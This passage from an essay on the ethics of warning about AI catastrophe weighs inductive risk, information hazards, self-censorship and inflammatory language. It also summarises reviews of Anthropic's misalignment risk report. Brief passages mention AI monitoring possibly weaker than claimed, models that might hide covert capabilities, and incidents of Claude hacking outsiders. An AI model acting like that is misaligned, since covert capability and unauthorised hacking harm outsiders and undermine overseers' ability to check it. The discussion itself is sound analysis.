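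She could write "a real possibility" instead of "20%", but this hides her estimate from careful readers and may not reassure the others. Some might well take the phrase to mean more than 20%, just as some readers of climate reports misjudged "very unlikely". But if she honestly can't choose between 5% and 40%, giving that range is more accurate than giving a single figure.

Finally, she could send the paper only to the developer and a regulator. For the 12% result this may be a sensible first step, because both recipients can do something about the model. It works badly for the forecast, because everybody has a stake in it. Outside experts couldn't check it, and if it leaked, the public would learn of the danger and the secrecy at the same time.

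### How much evidence does a warning need?

Researchers also have to consider consequences earlier, when they decide whether they have enough evidence to make a claim. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

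Suppose that missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Then a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, because at 1% the expected losses are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). But a researcher who warns about a 2% risk must still state the probability as 2%.

The philosopher Heather Douglas developed Rudner's argument using research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins cause cancer, governments will restrict useful industries needlessly, and if they wrongly conclude that dioxins are harmless, people will fall ill. Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for considering both errors. But she holds that values may influence only how much evidence scientists demand, and may not replace evidence. On this view, a researcher may ask for better data before warning of a catastrophe, provided she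 also considers the harm of missing one. Climate scientists who erred on the side of least drama may have neglected that harm. The researcher may not, however, use the danger of publishing a warning as a reason to conclude that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Gregor Betz, another philosopher, replies that scientists can avoid such value judgements by reporting their uncertainty instead of a verdict. They can give a range, or say what follows from different assumptions, and leave elected politicians to decide which risks to accept. Rudner had anticipated a simple version of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which could also be a mistake. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as facts that everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic. He cites the IPCC's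 guidance on uncertainty as an example.

Statements that are very unlikely to be wrong may be of little use. "Nobody can rule out that AI will kill everyone" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two. A researcher who wants to help people decide something has to say more than that, and so accept some risk of error.

Stephen John, who criticises Betz's argument, points out that public statements reach people who need different amounts of evidence. An insurer may want to hear about a 1% risk, while a minister who would have to close an industry may want near certainty. A private adviser can adapt to one client, but a scientist speaking in public can't adapt to everyone, so John favours a high, fixed standard that nearly everyone in the audience could accept. Nobody could announce an AI catastrophe as an established result under that standard. A researcher could still report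 that experts disagree widely, and could give an estimate labelled as her own, as Evan Hubinger did.

None of these arguments supports hiding a sound claim because a reader may attack somebody. Inductive risk concerns the harm that results from being wrong, but people can also misuse a correct forecast. More evidence for the forecast wouldn't stop them and might make them more determined.

### True information that does harm

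In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious examples are technical, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, but Bostrom also includes risks from how information is presented. A vivid description can set off reactions that dry prose would not, and repeating a known fact can draw an attacker's attention to it.

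True information can also do harm when combined with a false belief. Bostrom imagines a man committed to obeying a scripture who learns, correctly, that it tells him to drink sea water. Similarly, someone might accept a forecast of extinction and wrongly believe that killing an executive would prevent it. Bostrom says that in some such cases the danger comes from having only part of the information, and the best response may be to provide more. For some other hazards, he suggests choosing a better format or context. A researcher can do either without removing anything from a finding.

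Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He leaves open whether society should restrict some research, but thinks that perhaps the strongest reason against doing so is itself an information hazard. Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may destroy them.

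### Who should decide?

Several people often know the same dangerous fact, and any one of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

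If the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. Since the most optimistic person decides for everyone, the chance that a group of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841^N, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

The same calculation applies in reverse when any one person can block an action. If a warning has a true value of +1, and so is worth publishing, but any of four managers can stop it, at least one will do so about half the time. A company that requires several people to approve each paper could therefore suppress many useful warnings even if none of the reviewers were trying to protect the company.

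Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to become less willing to act, or to block others, on their judgement alone. Such people could share their reasoning, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following February.

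History does not clearly support this advice, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants others to hold back should point to a specific harm. One commenter adds that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, an assumption that fails when the people who prefer silence have something to hide.

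Both objections matter for AI companies, whose staff may have money and reputations at stake. The curse is a serious concern when disclosure can't be undone, as with an unpatched security hole. It matters much less for forecasts of extinction, which have been public for years, so one researcher's silence would not keep them secret.

### Weighing a change with numbers

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, can help a researcher decide whether to change a warning. The change is worth making if

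m × H > u × B

where m is the fall in the probability of misuse, H is the harm that misuse would do, u is the fall in the warning's uptake, meaning the probability that people act on it, and B is the benefit if they do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a draft warning has a 0.3% chance of prompting an attack that kills two people, and a 0.01% chance of leading to a safety rule that saves 1,000. The draft calls AI executives murderers. Deleting the insult would lower the chance of an attack to 0.2%, but it would also make the warning less striking and lower the chance of the safety rule to 0.0099%.

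| Change | Lives saved, on average | Lives lost, on average | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the insult | 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 | 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001 | Yes |
| Withhold the warning | 0.003 × 2 = 0.006 | 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 | No |

Deleting the insult saves twice as many lives as it loses, while withholding the warning loses about 17 times as many as it saves. But deleting the insult would no longer be worthwhile if it lowered the warning's chance of success by 3% instead of 1%, and nobody can measure a difference that small. It may not lower that chance at all. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that yelling venom at opponents fails to convince most observers, and if he is right, deleting the insult would make the warning safer and more persuasive.

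The model fails when the warning is about extinction. If the warning could save eight billion people, a deletion that lowered its chance of success by even one in a billion would cause eight deaths on average, far more than the deletion would prevent. A campaigner could use this to defend any insult, or even a lie, by claiming that it made the warning slightly more effective. A critic could reverse the result by supposing that the warning speeds up an AI race. The result depends entirely on probabilities that neither of them knows.

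Some choices, such as leaving out an executive's home address, don't require guessing how readers might misuse a warning. Whatever the researcher predicts about misuse, to be honest they must choose only among versions that are true and that leave readers with the same finding.

### How often do researchers hold back?

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) brings together surveys of academics, including a national survey of US faculty in which 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The share rises to 91% if it includes everyone at least somewhat likely to self-censor in any setting, including meetings and social media, but some of that is probably ordinary tact.

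More worryingly, in a survey of 468 American psychology professors, those who believed that taboo conclusions were true censored themselves more than those who didn't. Anyone who judged opinion in the field by what professors said openly would therefore have underestimated support for those conclusions.

Clark and colleagues argue that scientists who suppress research often want to protect colleagues or vulnerable groups. They cite some evidence that people overestimate the harm research will do, and suggest testing this by comparing predictions of harm with what later happened. They accept that caution may be reasonable when publication would create an extreme and demonstrable danger, such as a higher risk of a pandemic. A forecast of extinction doesn't create such a danger, because it contains no instructions.

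Many of the 39 authors had already taken a position on the subject. Heterodox Academy (2023), a group that campaigns for open inquiry in universities, counted 24 of them as members. The surveys also rely on academics' self-reports, and the taboos mostly concern subjects such as race and sex. The surveys show that self-censorship is common enough to take seriously, but not how often AI researchers practise it.

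The evidence about AI companies consists of a few reports, mostly from insiders. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that made its Gemini model look worse than competitors' models.

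That December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, had told colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR wrote that it had come to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples withheld from the public version of an Anthropic risk report.

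The insiders who spoke to journalists may have had grievances, and companies can have good reasons to keep some details private. None of these reports describes a company hiding a finding for fear of a violent reader. But a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could easily give that reason, and outsiders who hadn't seen the result couldn't tell whether that was the real reason. Vaccine researchers face the same suspicion when they hold back unwelcome results.

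### The demand for silence

Some critics want people to stop saying that AI could end humanity, however carefully they say it. Their demand resembles what lawyers call a heckler's veto. PEN America, which defends free expression, uses the term for opponents who block or drown out a speech, but also for institutions that restrict speech because they expect a hostile response. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason, the US government generally violates the First Amendment if it gives in to the threat of such a response, and a private university would act against academic freedom by doing the same.

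If one attack were enough to end discussion of a subject, the most dangerous person in the audience would decide what everyone else could hear. People who wanted to silence a movement would also have a reason to stage an attack in its name. Both problems would arise even though critics of AI warnings are not the government and the suspect in the April attack agreed with the warnings.

The same rule would silence optimists. Mowshowitz writes that some supporters of faster AI development have threatened or called for violence against people who want to slow it down. They reason that AI can cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If one of them attacked a campaigner for slower development, the rule would forbid people from saying that AI might cure cancer.

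If the forecast of extinction is right, silence could also lead to everyone's death, because governments are unlikely to prevent a danger that nobody describes to them. People who have already read the forecast would still remember it. Clark and colleagues worry that when established scientists avoid a sensitive subject, extremists may be the only ones discussing it. A frightened reader would then still find the forecast, but no experts explaining how uncertain it is and why it doesn't justify violence.

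The best argument for restraint still allows researchers to give warnings. Critch's objection to activism suggests that repeating a familiar forecast may do more harm than good. The forecast may also be wrong, in which case any violence it provoked would have served no purpose. People can also state it without some of the most inflammatory language.

Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies "brought this on themselves", even if they think this is accurate. He would keep the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI, provided the speaker believes it, because it describes cause and effect without assigning blame. A writer who follows this advice may have to leave out a sincere moral judgement, but his readers will still learn everything he knows about the danger.

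Mowshowitz also thinks it is acceptable to call Mythos, Anthropic's model, a "weapon of mass destruction". That is harder to defend by his own standard. Readers would learn more about what the model can do from "It can find and exploit security holes in widely used software", and would be less likely to think of its developers as mass killers.

The argument about repetition gives a researcher no reason to withhold a new test result or an estimate she has revised because of one.

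## Which framing duties could AI risk researchers accept?

No professional body appears to have published a code for communicating AI risk. A few existing rules cover parts of the problem, but none deals with readers who might turn violent. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, asks members in its 2018 code of ethics to explain the effects of computing to the public clearly and respectfully, and to respond to misleading information about it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In 2022, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton published a list of 18 pitfalls for journalists, most of which concern hype.

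Few messages about AI risk have been tested. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, showed Americans and Dutch people articles and videos about extinction from AI to measure how much these raised their awareness of it. Such a test can help campaigners get attention, but it can't show whether an article also makes violence seem more acceptable. The duties proposed since the April attack therefore rest mostly on argument and on experience in other fields, such as the IPCC's rules for stating uncertainty and the guidelines for reporting suicide.

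### Probabilities, conditions and recommendations

Forecasters could commit to saying how likely a catastrophe is, by when, and under which conditions. According to The AI Daily Brief, Dean Ball thinks arguments about extinction are prone to stir up violence because of their certainty. If he is right, honest figures would help, since a reader who hears "20%" has more reason to wait and to doubt himself than one who hears that death is certain. Nobody seems to have tested this.

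The conditions attached to a probability can change the message as much as the figure does. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that everyone dies if somebody builds AI far more capable than people, and a 30% chance that somebody builds it by 2036. The chance that both happen is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A reader who hears only the 90% figure will think the danger is more than three times as large as the researcher does. The reader also won't learn that a law that cut the chance of somebody building it from 30% to 10% would reduce the danger to 9%, even if nobody found a way to make such AI safe.

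The main drawback of giving a number is false precision. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. This is a good objection to a bare number, but a researcher can give a range and label it a personal judgement. Others object to any number at all. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some accuse forecasters of "using probability as a weapon" merely for saying that the chance of everyone dying is uncomfortably high.

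This duty won't make every warning milder, because it requires someone who is nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone to say so. Ball's worry about certainty fully applies to such a warning.

Researchers could also distinguish between findings, forecasts and recommendations. "AI poses unacceptable risks" combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger people should tolerate, though it sounds like a single fact. If the writer states the two separately, a reader can accept the estimate and argue about the judgement.

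Cotra complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has some structure, since its chapter on misalignment makes eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the chapter's list of limitations begins with the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes. But outsiders can't easily falsify a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". The chapter is also more than sixty pages long, so most people will only read a summary of it.

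Campaigners have the most to lose from this separation, because a speech loses force when the speaker stops to sort its sentences into three kinds. They could put the distinctions in a longer supporting document instead, as Schneider advised climate scientists to do.

### Accusations and insults

The duty to check accusations carefully also covers claims about motives. Mowshowitz sets an especially high bar for accusing people of not believing what they say. He knows of nobody who fakes a fear of extinction from AI, and he thinks most people who say they aren't worried are sincere too. One of his readers replied that he accuses people of bad faith all the time, which suggests the rule is hard to follow.

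A strict standard may also keep critics from saying something true, because much of the evidence about an executive's motives is inside the company, where they may not have access to it. But critics can meet the standard without being mild. Altman later said he regretted calling the *New Yorker* article about him "incendiary". Mowshowitz thought the article was fair and accurate, as far as he could tell, and that if anything in it was incendiary, it was the facts.

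The most contested proposal, from Mowshowitz's essay on the attack, is to criticise people's actions without calling them murderers.

| Stop saying, even if it seems accurate | Acceptable, if the speaker believes it |
|---|---|
| That people are "murderers" or "evil", and especially "mass murderers" or "child murderers" | That if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies |
| "What did you expect?" and similar remarks | How probable a catastrophe is, overall or under a stated condition |
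| That the AI companies "brought this on themselves" | That creating minds more powerful than humans is an existential threat |
| That violence is the "inevitable result" of not stopping the companies | That Mythos or a similar model is a "weapon of mass destruction" |

The first list is in some tension with the heading above the second, "Speak The Truth Even If Your Voice Trembles", though how much depends on the phrase. "Murderer" normally implies an intention to kill, and hardly anyone who fears AI believes that its developers intend that. For most speakers the word is inaccurate, so they lose nothing by dropping it. Another of his readers objected that drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they never intended, because the deaths were foreseeable. But courts usually convict such drivers of a lesser crime than murder, so the example better supports calling developers reckless.

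"Evil" is different, because a speaker can sincerely mean it, but it is still only a moral judgement. The ban on "inevitable result" comes closer to suppressing a finding, because that phrase contains a forecast. Mowshowitz himself makes a milder forecast, that the situation will become more tense and that keeping it peaceful will take more work. A terrorism researcher with evidence that attacks will increase if governments ignore the public should publish it. She should avoid the word "inevitable", which no evidence could support, and any suggestion that the victims of the attacks deserve them. She could write "I expect more attacks, and they will be wrong", which gives the forecast without excusing anyone.

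Mowshowitz reports that the writer Andy Masley also urged caution in describing particular people, and compared the issue to how people talk about abortion. The comparison is useful because many opponents of abortion sincerely think that it kills a child. They can say so and campaign for a law without calling a named doctor a murderer, a difference that mattered for the safety of doctors shown on "wanted" posters in the 1990s.

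Ball says people who want a pause call him and others like him murderers and traitors. This pattern is probably not unique to them, as he claims it is. Mowshowitz points out that prominent politicians in both American parties very often break the rules on his first list. Mowshowitz avoids the word "traitor" himself but calls that case complicated.

Politer language may do little to prevent violence. A 2023 review by Rachel Kleinfeld of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by the AI Daily Brief, found that experiments that made supporters of opposing parties feel warmer towards each other did not change their attitudes to violence. Kalmoe's experiments with violent metaphors suggest that language can affect those attitudes, but only in some people. The better reasons to drop the insults are that they are mostly unfair and seldom persuade anyone.

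Specific criticism can also get an answer. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, drew up a list of things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its professed caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts nine, including the company's decision to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. The list gave Dario Amodei much more to answer than an accusation of murder would have, and he replied at length, disputing several items and agreeing that some of the examples were mistakes. He added that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

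### Lawful responses and the rejection of violence

Researchers can also include in a warning lawful ways for readers to act on it. After the attack, Jeff Ladish, an AI safety researcher, implored anyone considering violence not to commit it, and told them "There are actual ways to help". According to The AI Daily Brief, research shows that people who think democratic channels work are less likely to support violence. That fits the theory that despair about politics adds to the danger of violence, but it doesn't show that a paragraph about writing to a legislator would change a desperate reader's mind.

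Researchers may object that recommending policy isn't their job. Someone who tests AI models for a living may know little about legislation, and recommending a bill turns a report on an experiment into advocacy. He could instead mention several responses others have proposed, from mandatory testing to an international treaty, and say that he is not choosing between them. He also shouldn't offer false hope, for example by presenting a public consultation as a way to prevent extinction when he thinks it is a sham.

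The wording needs some care. In its statement after the attack, PauseAI said that it "is that peaceful path" and that a thriving pause movement was needed to avoid extreme situations like this. Mowshowitz thought that such talk risked inflaming the situation for little gain. A nervous listener may hear it as a threat that violence will follow if the movement fails. A campaigner can say which law she wants and how to support it without mentioning violence.

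When writers discuss violence, they could say that it is morally wrong as well as ineffective. After the attack, Nate Soares made the practical argument, among others, that people who kill for a cause make leaders feel like cowards "caving to terrorists" if they support it. An X user called Accelerate Harder complained that condemnations of this kind mainly weigh good and bad consequences.

Adding the moral reason suits books, speeches and interviews better than technical papers. A closing reminder not to kill anybody would be out of place in a paper on how models behave in tests, and it might even suggest that other readers were considering violence.

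### Misquotations and headlines

Researchers could also promise to correct prominent misreadings of their work, including flattering ones. The evaluation group METR (2026) published such a correction, in which one of the main authors clarified its best-known paper. The paper measures an AI system's "time horizon", which refers to how much human labour the system can replace, measured by how long people need for the same tasks. Many people take it to be how long the system can work on its own. The author still believed in the core results, but thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

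The correction came nine months after the paper. The measured horizons had grown about sixfold by then, so many people had presumably repeated the mistake with larger and larger numbers. Nobody can answer every wrong post, and an answer may spread the error further. Researchers could reasonably limit themselves to correcting a misreading once a major newspaper, a government or a company relies on it.

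It is better to prevent misreadings by planning for the headline. After Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This is close to what he said, but it omits the decade. It also puts "could" after the percentage, which confuses the chance that AI will kill everyone with the chance that it will be able to.

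Before publishing, researchers can write a headline they would accept. They can also put the figure, the period it covers and the words "my own estimate" in one short sentence, which makes them harder for a reporter to separate, though editors will sometimes cut the sentence anyway.

Planning for the press can also turn into spin. A company might highlight the least embarrassing item in a long document, and reporters may do the same without being asked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with its new rating for misalignment risk, which had changed from "very low" to "low". The article treats a different disclosure as the most serious: for eleven months, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations. The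 rating change is much easier to put in a headline, whichever disclosure is worse.

### Three summaries of one review

METR's review of that rating shows how much a summary can change a finding. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

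The following summaries are invented, and each contains only statements that the review supports.

| Version | Summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Outside experts say Anthropic's evidence falls far short of ruling out misaligned AI, and doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. | That the experts thought the risk was low |
| Reassuring | Outside experts agree with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is low. | Why it was low, which models they meant, and their doubts about the methods |
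| Careful | METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR is not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. | How METR reached its judgement, and dangers other than misalignment |

Someone who reads only the alarming version may conclude that the experts found an immediate danger. The reassuring version may do more harm in the long run, because it leaves out the reason for the reassurance. Good safeguards might also protect people from next year's models, but limited capabilities will not, since developers are working to remove the limits. A legislator who read only the reassuring version could reasonably decide that there was no hurry.

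Even the careful version leaves out facts that affect how much weight the judgement deserves. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR changed some minor wording after the company commented. The reviewers disclosed all this at the top, which is good practice for anyone assessing a company with its permission. A summary with room for another sentence should at least mention that the review relied on Anthropic's own account.

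A headline has room for about ten words. Mowshowitz's newsletter used "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which covers both halves of METR's verdict but omits the reason, and "affirms" is too strong for a best guess. The equally short "AI risk low mainly because models are limited, evaluators say" gives the reason but omits the doubts about the methods. The reason is probably more useful to somebody thinking about future models, though a regulator who depends on those methods might prefer a headline that includes the doubts.

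METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on much more private data, concerns the risk that AI speeds up AI research. It solves the problem well. In a single sentence at the top, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low and adds that the models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold. A reporter who quotes only one of these points has to visibly cut the sentence.

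METR's case is fairly easy because its best guess was reassuring. If the reviewers had thought a catastrophe likely, a careful summary would have had to include that judgment and would have frightened people.

### Researchers, campaigners, executives and journalists

Researchers know the evidence best, so they have the strongest duty to say how likely a harm is and under what conditions, and to correct misreadings. They have less of a duty to offer remedies, particularly when they write for a few hundred specialists.

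Campaigners ask people to act, so they should say clearly what action they want and reject violence when they address a crowd. They may simplify and appeal to emotion, but they should not misstate the estimated risk. They can be forceful within these limits. Mowshowitz disagreed with many of the arguments in a PauseAI document about Mythos but found no fault with its rhetoric on first reading. Many people who warn about AI are both researchers and campaigners, and they should make clear whether they are reporting an estimate or asking for support.

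Executives can reduce the danger they describe, so Abrams wants them to match apocalyptic warnings with careful development. They also have commercial reasons to exaggerate or to reassure, and their reassurances need as much checking as anyone's warnings. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

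Executives will find it hard to please everyone. Platformer found traces of the industry's usual existential language in Altman's post asking for calm. Mowshowitz had the opposite objection. He thought the post was irresponsible because Altman wrote that AI "will not all go well" but left out the possibility of a disaster from which people could not recover. An executive who has called AI an existential threat should either repeat the claim when he discusses the risks or explain why he has changed his mind.

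Journalists choose the headline and decide which details to print. The San Francisco Standard printed Altman's address and a picture of his house in its report on the shots fired nearby, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He called this the most irresponsible reaction and feared that similar details in earlier coverage had led to the shooting. There is no good evidence for that, since OpenAI said nobody had targeted the house. Still, readers did not need the address to understand the story.

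People who promote AI should take the same care, since some of them also call their opponents murderers. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, reported that an investor had called for violence against him. Promoters should also attach probabilities and conditions to their promises. "AI will cure cancer" is as much a forecast as "AI will kill everyone", and people who believe that promise may accept a great deal of risk because of it.

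Optimistic forecasts can also frighten people. The AI Daily Brief cites a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* which found that expecting economic decline motivates political violence more than existing poverty or inequality does. Mowshowitz expects that over several years most violence connected with worries about AI will have nothing to do with extinction. If both are right, an executive who tells investors that AI will soon do most people's jobs is also warning the people who hold those jobs. He should tell them how likely he thinks this is and what they can lawfully do to influence it.
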